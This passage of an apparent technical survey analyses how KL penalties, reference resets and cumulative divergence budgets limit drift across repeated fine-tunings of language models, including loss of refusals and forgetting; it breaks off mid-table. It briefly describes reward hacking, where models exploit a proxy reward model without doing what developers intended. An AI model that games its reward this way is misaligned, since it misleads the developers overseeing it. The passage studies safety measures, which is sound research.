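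The guarantee also has a limitation for safety, because it protects only the responses with the highest reward. If the reward favours complying with a dangerous request, compliance counts as the "best response", so the resets preserve its coverage while refusals disappear.

### What resets do to the total change

One round of training with a KL penalty towards the original has the optimum π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β). If the developer then resets the reference to π₁ and trains again on the same reward, the new optimum is

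π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β).

After K rounds it is

π_K ∝ π₀ · exp(K·r/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/K)).

K exact rounds at coefficient β lead to the same model as one round at β/K with the original model as reference. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore allow as much total change as a single round at β = 0.1, even though each of the ten is more tightly limited.

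Suppose one response gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the original model gives that response 0.1% of the time, and β = 1. Each round then multiplies the odds of that response, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β) ≈ 2.72.

| Rounds | Probability of the response | Divergence of the latest round | Path sum | Direct divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.51 |
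| 7 | 52.3% | 0.122 | 0.28 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.029 | 0.48 | 6.43 |

No round moves the model by more than 0.122 nats, so all ten would have passed a per-update limit of 0.125 nats. Over those ten rounds, the model goes from giving the response one time in a thousand to giving it almost every time.

The figure of 0.125 comes from a general bound. As 1/β grows from zero, the divergence of the optimum from its reference grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so the divergence from one exact round cannot exceed 1/(8β²) nats. In this sense, a KL penalty towards the latest model already limits each update. Replacing β with β/K gives a bound of K²/(8β²) on the direct divergence after K rounds, the same quadratic growth as for aligned Gaussian updates.

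In the example, the direct divergence eventually levels off at log(1000), or 6.9 nats, as the model comes to give the rewarded response every time. This ceiling depends only on the response's original probability, p₀, so changing β or the per-update limit doesn't lower it. Rarity also gives little protection, since the response reaches 50% probability after roughly β · log(1/p₀) rounds. With β = 1, that is 7 rounds for a response that starts at one in a thousand, 14 for one in a million and 21 for one in a billion.

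These numbers assume that each round reaches its exact optimum, but in practice a run can hardly reinforce a response that it never samples. Shu and colleagues show that resets help here too, because later rounds sample from an improved model. In the example, 50 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of including the rewarded response, while ten samples in each of five rounds would have a 57% chance. This comparison favours resets because it assumes that the early rounds raise the probability of a response they may not have seen. In the experiments, which trained on weighted samples, drawing new samples from the improved model raised the best accuracy on maths and coding tests by 1.0 to 1.7 points over using a single fixed set, though these were single runs without matched budgets.

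A chain of fine-tunings usually has a different reward in each round. The exponents still add up, as Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, note. They trained models that answer questions about images in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones, and reset the reference after each stage. In theory the result approximates

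π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β), rescaled.

Whatever the rewards have in common therefore accumulates. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for medicine, then law, then code and so on, always with β = 0.1, and each reward function happens to score a compliant answer only 0.1 higher than a refusal. Each round multiplies the odds of compliance by about 2.72, so ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000.

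### The same optimum with a better result

If only the optimum mattered, resets would just be an indirect way to lower β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true reward exactly. During training, the models' reward came only from a proxy, a smaller reward model trained on about 278,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model.

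One set of runs kept the initial model as the reference, and another reset the reference every 200 gradient steps. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
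| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A test of the β/K formula compared a run with resets and β = 0.3 to a fixed-reference run with β = 0.06. The two should have the same optimum after five rounds, since 0.3/5 = 0.06. At step 1,200, their proxy rewards were about the same, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Five rounds of 200 steps would end at step 1,000, so the comparison point doesn't exactly match the formula.

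Lowering β did not match the effect of the resets at any of the fixed values tested, when the gold score was plotted against the divergence from the initial model. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number, so that the optimum was the same in every round, beat a constant β but still fell short of the resets. This comparison is the best evidence for a moving reference, because it separates the effect of the reference from that of a weaker penalty.

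Their explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions of the reward. If a tiny change to a response makes the proxy reward jump, the proxy is probably wrong, because the real quality of a summary seldom changes so abruptly. Models that exploit these jumps are reward hacking, meaning they score well without doing what the developer wanted. Within each round, the gradient was large at first and shrank only after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward became less sensitive to random changes in the weights, and the proxy became more accurate on the model's own responses. The next round started from there, and the penalty kept the model near a region where the proxy could be trusted. The mathematical argument assumes Gaussian outputs and a smooth reward, so for language models the explanation rests on the measurements.

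The advantage did not carry over reliably to a second task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with GPT-4.1-Nano as the judge, resets won 17.4% of comparisons against 16.9% for a fixed reference with a 0.5B model, 27.1% against 27.6% with a 1.5B model, and 49.2% against 52.8% with a 3B model. A direct penalty on the size of the gradient, with no reference model, did better than both at every size and reached 59.2% for the largest. If flatness is what helps, a developer can get it without moving the reference. Developers need the most help when their reward model is inaccurate, but when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with different reward models, resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate one.

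### Recovering from a bad update

The method of Liu and colleagues, constrained variational policy optimisation, gives per-update limits a more direct role in safety. It is for agents such as robots, with a stated limit on the expected cost of unsafe actions. Each round has two steps:

1. Compute the distribution over actions that earns the most reward, subject to the cost limit and to a divergence of at most ε₂ from the current policy. Neural networks estimate each action's future reward and cost, and given those estimates this is a convex problem with an exact solution.
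2. Train the policy network to imitate that distribution, with a cap of ε on the divergence between the old policy and the new one. This cap puts the older policy first.

The second step can go wrong because neural networks do not always learn what their developers intend. Suppose the current policy is safe and training then moves it in the worst possible direction. If ε is smaller than ε₂, the old safe policy is still within ε₂ of the new one, so the next round's computation has at least one safe solution available and will find the best safe one. This one-step recovery guarantee ensures only that the next round has a safe target. The policy may be unsafe in the meantime, and the network may miss the target.

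After two bad updates in a row, the safe policy has to be within ε₂ of a policy two steps away, and proving this requires some form of triangle inequality. Liu and colleagues assume a Gaussian policy, as is common for continuous movements, and use the older of the two Gaussian bounds to show that ε < ε₂/8 is enough when the updates are small. The exact bound would allow ε to be almost ε₂/4. They say that for longer runs of bad updates, ε would have to shrink faster than the number of updates grows, which makes training slow. They suggest one or two steps should be enough in practice.

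Without the Gaussian assumption, the two-step guarantee fails. In the earlier example, a response went from a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 0.01 in two small updates. The reverse of this is a language model losing a safe response it used to give 1% of the time. Measured with the older model first, the divergences for the two updates are 0.036 and 0.099 nats, while the divergence between the original and the final model is 9.9 nats. With ε = 0.1 and ε₂ = 1, both updates are within the limit, but the original is far outside the region that the next round can search. Some other safe policy might still be in range, but this isn't guaranteed.

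Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or drive in circles without hitting obstacles or leaving a safe zone. When they removed the cap on each update, the agent exceeded the cost limit in one task and earned less reward in two others. The cap therefore affected safety in these tests, even though it isn't based on distance from the starting policy.

### Whether distance from the original matters

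One objection is that none of these methods limits the model's total movement from the original, and resets also erase the record of how far it has moved. After the ten rounds in the table above, the eleventh starts with a penalty of zero.

Defenders of per-update limits can answer that the limits were never meant to control distance from the original. Developers fine-tune a model to change it, and the original may be worse. The medical model had to move away from its pretrained parent to become safer than it. Three of the four summarisation models also did better with a moving reference than with a tuned penalty towards the initial model. A developer who cares about unsafe behaviour should measure and limit it directly, as Liu and colleagues do with their cost limit, and use the divergence cap only to make sure that each update can be trusted.

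Limiting each update works well when the developer can measure everything they care about, but with a chat model they usually can't. The original model has many habits that no reward function measures, such as refusing certain requests or admitting uncertainty. A penalty for moving away from the original at least discourages losing them. If the reference is reset to the latest model after each round, the penalty discourages a loss only in the round when it happens, because the next reference already includes that loss.

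The ten-round example shows how hard it then is to go back. Suppose the rewarded response turns out to be harmful, and the developer runs one more round at β = 1 with a reward of 1 for every other response. If the reference is the latest model, the harmful response falls from 96% to 89%, and getting back to 0.1% takes ten such rounds. If the reference is the original, the harmful response falls to 0.04% at the optimum of that single round. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original, to return to or to use as a second, fixed reference.

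## The case for summing change along the path

A company that trains its own chain of models can keep a copy of the original, but someone who downloads the twentieth generation of a public model may have no way to get one. The model's Hugging Face tag names only its parent, and the owner of an earlier ancestor may have deleted it or never released it. But everyone who fine-tunes a model has both the old and new versions when they do it. Each owner could measure the change between them, add it to a running total in the model's documentation, and pass the total on.

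A running total also counts changes that are later reversed. The Gaussian path of five moves out and five back ended where it began, so comparing its endpoints shows no change. But if the model halfway along such a path served customers for six months, or generated training data for later models, the changes mattered. Comparing every version with the original would also detect them, but that requires access to the original.

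Summing change along the path requires a measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The sum is then at least as large as the change measured directly between the original and final models, so a cap on the sum also caps the direct change. KL divergence is unsuitable because its sum can be close to zero however far the model has moved.

### Measures that add

Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any one event, equals half the sum of the differences for all responses:

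TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

When compliance rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, the two distances are 0.09 and 0.40, which add up to the direct distance of 0.49.

Hellinger distance is

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(y) · Q(y))).

The Hellinger distance is, apart from a constant factor, the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two models' probabilities. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, and it lies between 0 and 1.

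Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each model with M, the even mixture of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The mixture can produce anything that either model can, so the divergence is always finite, with a maximum of log 2. The divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, but its square root does. Rostami and colleagues use the square root during training to help decide which groups of weights to freeze, though they compare histograms of Fisher information values, not models' outputs.

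In the Fisher metric, a small update Δ has length √(ΔᵀFΔ), where F is the Fisher information matrix. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its tiny steps, and no path between two models is shorter than the Fisher-Rao distance between them. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) warns that F is difficult to compute for large models and that approximations to it often work poorly. For small updates, √(2 · KL) gives almost the same length without computing F.

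The table shows these measures for the three paths, each made up of ten Gaussian updates of 0.01 nats. The sum is the same for all three.

| Measure | Sum of ten updates | Direct, same direction | Direct, right angles | Direct, out and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0 |
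| Fisher length | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

KL divergence is the only measure for which the sum falls below the value measured directly between the original and final models. For the other four measures, the sum is close to exact when the updates point in the same direction and too high otherwise.

### Computing them for a language model

KL divergence is popular partly because it is easy to estimate: the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences for its tokens. Total variation has no such decomposition, but Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, show that it is still practical to estimate if both models reveal their token probabilities. One draws a response from either model with equal chance, multiplies out its probability under each, and averages

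|P(y) − Q(y)| / (P(y) + Q(y))

over many responses. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so no freak response can dominate the average. With 10,000 responses the standard error is at most 0.005. The same responses and probabilities also yield the Hellinger distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The harder problem is noise from the software that runs the models. Price and colleagues ran identical weights of a small Qwen model on two popular inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, and measured the distance between them. For responses of 500 tokens, the total variation distance was 0.586. About half came from responses containing a token that one engine's cut-off had excluded, and such tokens would make the KL divergence infinite. Rescoring the same responses in batches of a different size changed the estimate to 0.363 or 0.423.

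An owner who switched engines without changing any weights could add 0.586 to the running total, and two such switches would take it past 1, the largest value total variation can have. Each owner would have to run the old and new models on the same engine under the same conditions, and score each response repeatedly to average out the noise. All owners would also have to use the same prompts.

### Pinsker's inequality

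Owners who have only measured KL divergences can still get an additive total. Pinsker's inequality states that, in nats,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q)/2).

Total variation is the same in both orders, so either order of the KL divergence will do. Write KLₖ for the divergence of update k, KL(πₖ ‖ πₖ₋₁). The triangle inequality and then Pinsker's give

TV(πₙ, π₀) ≤ TV(π₁, π₀) + … + TV(πₙ, πₙ₋₁) ≤ √(KL₁/2) + … + √(KLₙ/2).

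By Pinsker's inequality, an update of 0.01 nats moves the model a total variation distance of at most √0.005, or about 0.071, so ten such updates move it at most 0.71. This means no event's probability can have changed by more than 71 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee but a valid one. Adding the KL divergences first, to get 0.1 nats, and then applying Pinsker's inequality would give a bound of 0.22. That bound is false for the ten aligned updates, where the actual distance is 0.52.

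Taking square roots keeps the total from shrinking as the updates get smaller, because cutting a straight change into n equal updates divides each square root only by n.

*MMLA* proves this bound for an agent with a given interaction history. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can therefore change by no more than the same total. The paper describes such bounds as "conditional, not global safety proofs", because a divergence cap measured on the histories seen in training does not control behaviour on other histories. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same two inequalities for agents with a fixed cap on each update, and its drift bound grows in proportion to the number of updates.

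The bound grows steadily and soon becomes useless. At 0.01 nats per update, it passes 1 on the fifteenth update, after which it excludes nothing. Much smaller updates only delay this. *LoGRA* (2026), a method for more efficient reinforcement learning of language models, gives each update a "KL budget" that falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats over 300 updates. If every update used its full budget, the plain KL sum would be 0.033 nats, but the Pinsker total would pass 1 after just over 100 updates and finish at 2.1. The budget appears to be an average per token, so the bound stops being informative even for the choice of a single token.

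The sum of the square roots of the divergences stays finite over an endless chain only if the updates shrink fast enough. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) bounds the divergence of update k in proportion to 1/k³, which is fast enough. A bound proportional to 1/k² would not be. For example, bounds of 0.01/k² nats add up to only about 0.016 nats over an endless chain, but the sum of their square roots grows without limit.

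### Ratios multiply

The maximum log ratio is

A(P, Q) = the largest value of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all responses y,

with the newer model as P. Its sum bounds the direct value for a very simple reason. The ratio of a response's probability in the final model to its probability in the original is the product of the ratios for the individual updates, so the logs add. If each of ten updates at most doubles the probability of any response, each contributes at most log 2, and the total is 6.93. No response can have become more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

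The same factor applies to any event, such as "the model complies with this request", however rare it was originally. It also limits KL divergence, which is an average log ratio and so can't exceed the largest log ratio. After ten such updates, the direct KL divergence is therefore at most 6.93 nats.

Unfortunately, this measure is far too strict for ordinary fine-tuning. Making each of 500 tokens 10% more likely gives a log ratio of 48, nearly seven times the total for ten doublings. For the Gaussian updates in the table, the maximum log ratio is infinite, because the ratio keeps growing in the tails. Sampling also gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because the sample may not include the response with the largest ratio.

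One could instead enforce a cap during generation. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, caps KL divergence from a fixed safe model. It limits the divergence at each token and carries any unused allowance forward, keeping the whole response within a set total. Caps on each token's log ratio would likewise add up to a cap on the whole response. But the system's safety would then depend on every later owner keeping the cap in place and having access to the reference model.

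### What privacy accounting adds up

The most developed system for adding up log ratios comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) explains that if an analyst runs k such algorithms on the same data, the combination is kε-differentially private. This property, called composition, lets an organisation set a total privacy budget and subtract ε from it for each analysis.

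The privacy counterpart of repeated fine-tuning is group privacy, where k people's records change one after another, rather than composition. Each fine-tuning changes the model, while the set of possible responses stays the same. In composition, the two cases being compared (the data with the old record and with the new one) stay the same while the results accumulate. KL divergence does add in that setting, just as it adds over the tokens of a response.

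Pure differential privacy also gives a bound of kε for groups of size k, because it limits the probability ratio for every outcome, and these ratios multiply. A KL limit constrains only the average log ratio, so it can allow a large relative increase in the probability of a response that remains rare.

Bun and Steinke's version of differential privacy makes the contrast exact. It limits a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which range from KL divergence to the maximum log ratio. If the limit for one analysis is ρ, the limit for k analyses is kρ, but the limit for a group of k people is k²ρ, which Gaussian noise reaches. For ρ = 0.01 and k = 10, these limits are 0.1 and 1.0, which match the path sum and the direct KL divergence for ten aligned updates. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) shows that Rényi divergences obey a weaker triangle inequality, but this inequality combines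 divergences of different orders, so applying it requires more than a limit on KL divergence.

Privacy researchers have a way to make totals grow more slowly, known as strong composition, and fine-tuning can't borrow it. In the form given in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (2018), k analyses that are each ε-private have a total of

ε√(2k · log(1/δ)) + 2kε²,

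except for a small failure probability δ. For 1,000 analyses with ε = 0.01 and δ of one in a million, that is 1.86 instead of 10. The saving arises because each analysis uses fresh randomness, so the log ratios partly average out. In a chain of models, the log ratios all belong to the same response. If every update favours that response, nothing averages out and the full sum applies.

The bookkeeping does carry over. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes a filter, which enforces a budget fixed in advance, from an odometer, which keeps a running upper bound with no budget. Both allow each analysis to depend on earlier results, which complicates the mathematics, and the paper proves that an odometer must sometimes give a slightly worse bound than a filter. Owners who sum maximum log ratios would not have this difficulty, because the inequality holds for whatever series of models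 they actually produced, however they chose each update.

### Error budgets for self-modifying systems

Several recent proposals keep a cumulative budget for systems that change themselves, but they add up probabilities of error, not amounts of change. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. Attempt k may accept a change that is not an improvement with probability at most αₖ, and the αₖ must sum to at most δ. The probability of ever accepting such a change is then at most δ, because the probability of making at least one error is never more than the sum of the probabilities of each error.

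One schedule sets αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)). With δ at 5%, the first attempt is tested at the 2.5% level and the tenth at the 0.045% level, so later changes need much stronger evidence. In one simulation, the probability of accepting a modest real improvement was 29% at the 5% level and under 5% at the tenth attempt's level.

The experiments give little reason to think that the running total itself helps. When the system tuned the settings of a numerical integration program, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one bad change if changes were only screened quickly. With the cumulative budget, no runs did, but tuning took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on every change also let no bad changes through, needed fewer evaluations than the budget, and ended with slightly better settings. In synthetic tests, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from 3–4% to about 0.2%,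 but almost all the errors it avoided were accepting changes that had no effect.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this scheme for an agent with a frozen language model and adjustable software around it. A ledger records how much of a fixed error budget each modification uses. Sengupta treats it as an open conjecture whether the statistical guarantees still hold when the agent generates the data used to judge it. The component that tests edits to the software was too slow to include in the live coding experiments.

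In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider it too conservative to limit the chance of making any error at all. Their budget instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that cause an unacceptable loss, and each accepted update allows later tests to be more lenient. Across three benchmarks and two models, 2.8% of the updates it accepted were worse than the version they replaced, compared with 45.6% when the system accepted any update that scored higher.

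Their guarantee can miss a gradual decline because it counts an update as unacceptable only if the model loses at least a set tolerance relative to the version just before. With a tolerance of one percentage point, fifty updates could each lose slightly less than a point, and none would count as an error. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on medical prediction software studied this kind of decline as "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues' own rule avoids it by requiring strict improvement, but only in the score that the test measures. A model could improve on that score with every update, use the budget exactly as intended, and still lose its refusals.

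### Overcounting and long chains

The main objection to summing change along the path is that it counts repairs as further damage. When fine-tuning raises compliance from 1% to 50% and safety training brings it back to 10%, the total variation distances of the two steps add up to 0.89, while the direct distance from the original is 0.09. Under a cap of 0.9, the repair would use almost all of the remaining allowance. An owner close to the cap would therefore have a reason to leave the model unrepaired.

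Even without any reversals, the total exceeds the real change. For 100 equal updates at right angles to one another, the summed Fisher length is ten times the direct distance. Measuring more often can reduce a KL sum but can only increase a summed length, which can become enormous when a noisy training run wanders at every gradient step. Recording one entry per update is more sensible, although it misses excursions within an update.

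On long chains, the totals become uninformative. For the Gaussian updates of 0.01 nats, even the measured total variation distances add up to more than 1, the maximum possible distance, by the eighteenth update. Maximum log ratios have no upper limit, but thirty doublings could multiply a response's probability by over a billion, enough to make a one-in-a-billion response nearly certain.

The running total also requires trust, because an owner who has only the latest model can't check the entries that earlier owners made. A single missing entry removes the guarantee for the whole chain. The only way to restore it is to compare the current model with one from before the gap, which the running total was supposed to make unnecessary.

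Perhaps for these reasons, nobody seems to use a path sum of divergences or distances as a safety limit on repeated fine-tuning. *ENIGMA* (2025) comes closest in its measurements, reporting the cumulative Fisher-Rao length of a language model's training path alongside the direct distance at checkpoints up to step 2,000, but only to describe the training. *MMLA* has a ledger that blocks any operation exceeding the remaining budget, but the budget covers tokens, tool calls, time, updates, storage and energy, not divergence.

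## The case for measuring directly against the original

If safety testers found that the original model refuses dangerous requests, their results apply to a later model only as far as it still behaves like the original, regardless of the number and size of the updates in between. The direct divergence, KL(πₙ ‖ π₀), depends only on the original and final models, so a developer cannot lower it by splitting one large update into a hundred small ones.

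The ten rounds of training with reference resets, for example, all stayed within their per-update limit. Under a limit of 1 nat on the direct divergence, the fifth model would have passed at 0.51 nats and the sixth would have failed at 1.39 nats. The sixth model gave the rewarded response 29% of the time, compared with one time in a thousand for the original.

Measuring directly against the original lets a developer regain budget by repairing the model. Safety training that undoes most of a harmful change restores most of the budget that change used, whereas a path sum would count the training as further movement.

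### How a fixed reference caps the total

A KL penalty towards the original also limits the total divergence, and the proof is short. The original is one of the models that training could end with, and its own penalty is zero. The optimum π* must do at least as well:

average reward of π* − β · KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≥ average reward of π₀.

Rearranging gives

KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≤ Δr/β,

where Δr is the gain in average reward over the original. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use this cap to argue that a final round of preference training can do little damage to knowledge the model has just stored. (DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of better and worse responses and has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty.) Training does not have to reach the optimum. The cap holds for any model that scores at least as well as the original after subtracting the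 penalty.

If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and every round uses the original model as its reference, the divergence stays below 1/β regardless of the number of rounds. In the ten-round example with β = 1, a fixed reference would have kept the probability of the rewarded response at 0.27% after any number of rounds.

With resets, the same argument applies to each round separately, and summing over the rounds caps the path sum at Δr/β. In the example, that cap is 0.96 nats. The path sum is 0.48 nats, which is below the cap, but the direct divergence reaches 6.43 nats.

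The cap is loose at the values of β that developers use. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.05, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends at least 0.001. For a reward between 0 and 1, these values give caps of 20 and 1,000 nats, though the figures are only rough because both papers used GRPO, which rescales rewards. A developer who wants a budget of a few nats should set a hard limit and check the finished model against it.

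If the reward changes from medicine to law between rounds while the reference stays fixed, the optimum of the legal round is π₀ · exp(r_law/β), rescaled, which doesn't include the medical reward. The legal round would therefore undo the medical one on any prompts that both cover. To keep both, the developer has to train on the sum of the two rewards, which can be as high as 2, so the cap can rise to 2/β. The total can still grow with the number of tasks, but the developer can anticipate this.

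### RL's Razor

A limit on divergence is useful only if divergence correlates with something the developer cares about. The best-known evidence comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure of change that predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

"RL's Razor" fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, it trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. It used dozens of runs with different settings to compare models that did equally well on the new task. It measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six standard benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness,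 instruction following and coding. For the robot model, it measured the drop in performance on opening and closing drawers.

Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores but weakened the model's old abilities, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a large drop. In supervised runs on the chemistry task, models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all faced the same trade-off.

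Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting was best predicted by the average KL(π₀ ‖ π) between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, measured on the new task's prompts. For the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attributed the rest to noise in their estimates.

Hundreds of such runs would be too expensive with language models, so the researchers compared rival measures on a small image classifier. They pretrained it on images of digits and clothing, then taught it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, which meant that many different models could get a perfect score. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

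| Measure of change from the original | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, newer first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, unweighted | 0.34 |

Supervised and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, which suggests that the training method matters only through the model it produces. Shenfeld and colleagues also identified the perfect labelling of the digits closest to the original model in KL divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence for comparing endpoints, at least in a small classifier.

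Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original because it trains on the model's own responses, which is called on-policy training. Suppose the original answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, in many different wordings. Reinforcement learning can discard the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. The result is the closest model to the original that is always right, and its divergence, KL(newer ‖ original), is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. Supervised fine-tuning might instead teach the model one particular solution from another model. If the original gives that solution 1% of the time, a model that always gives it also scores 100%, but its divergence is log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats.

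To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, with and without on-policy data and with and without training against wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with less divergence and less forgetting, and training against wrong answers made little difference. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the successful model with the smallest KL(newer ‖ original). Neural networks do not meet those conditions exactly. The proof also uses the opposite order from the best predictor, KL(original ‖ newer), though both orders predicted well in the classifier.

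The evidence for a chain of fine-tunings has gaps. Every model had only one round of training, so no experiment tests whether the direct divergence predicts forgetting better than a path sum does after ten rounds. None of the benchmarks measured refusal of dangerous requests. It is also unclear why divergence predicts forgetting. The theorem in *TMS* relates divergence on a set of prompts to changes in scores on those same prompts, so it doesn't explain why divergence on chemistry questions predicted losses in coding and common sense in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to offer.

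### Later tests

Later work has been less encouraging. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement with two instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset of new knowledge, larger divergences correlated moderately with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

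*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the link between divergence and forgetting depends on the training method. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on an old task fell as divergence rose during training. Under GRPO, old accuracy stayed stable over a wider range of divergences. The same divergence in nats can therefore accompany very different losses in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also report that the link does not always hold in their experiments. In one comparison in *SAFE-DRIFT*, the method with the best scores on the reference tasks did not have the lowest divergence. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link in its theory of forgetting, so it adds no evidence that the link exists.

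A safety limit on divergence works only if models that move little are also damaged little. Rejecting the good GRPO models that moved far without forgetting would be wasteful but not unsafe. The limit would be unsafe if it accepted models that moved little but forgot a lot, and the negative correlations on BioASQ hint that such models exist.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such cases in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, based on an actual chain of fine-tunings. They trained models that answer questions about images on five recent tasks in succession (medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts). With GSPO, a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score across the tasks fell from 70.1%, measured just after it learned each one, to 55.9% at the end of the chain. Supervised fine-tuning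 caused more forgetting, with a drop from 62.8% to 40.3%. They argue that divergence on the new task's prompts can be used as a proxy for forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar, and that developers should measure divergence on the old tasks' prompts.

Luo and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. In the 4B model trained with GRPO, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 52.2% with the penalty and from 59.3% to 48.5% without it. The penalty seems to have helped there, but across three model sizes it gave no consistent gain in final accuracy and always made new tasks harder to learn. Chen and colleagues found about the same balance of learning and forgetting with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 as with no penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

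None of this contradicts *RL's Razor*. Luo and colleagues describe that paper as crediting the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues, who wrote it, used no penalty. They claim that models that end up close to the original forget less, and on-policy training already tends to keep a model close, so a penalty has little further effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points and its other scores, including two safety tests, by an average of 0.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered the other scores by an average of 36.4.

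### Adding the penalty to supervised fine-tuning

If that is right, a penalty should help most where training moves the model far. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested this by adding one to supervised fine-tuning:

training loss + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference was the instruction-tuned model that training started from. The cap from reward training still applies, with the drop in training loss replacing Δr.

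They trained models on mathematics or programming and then measured fifteen aspects of behaviour, including refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias and willingness to accept correction. Across four models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed these measures by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. For two of the models, they repeated the supervised runs with penalties of different strengths. They used a statistical test with a five-point margin to class each of 112 results as shifted, unchanged or undecided.

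| β | Shifted | Unchanged | Undecided | Average change |
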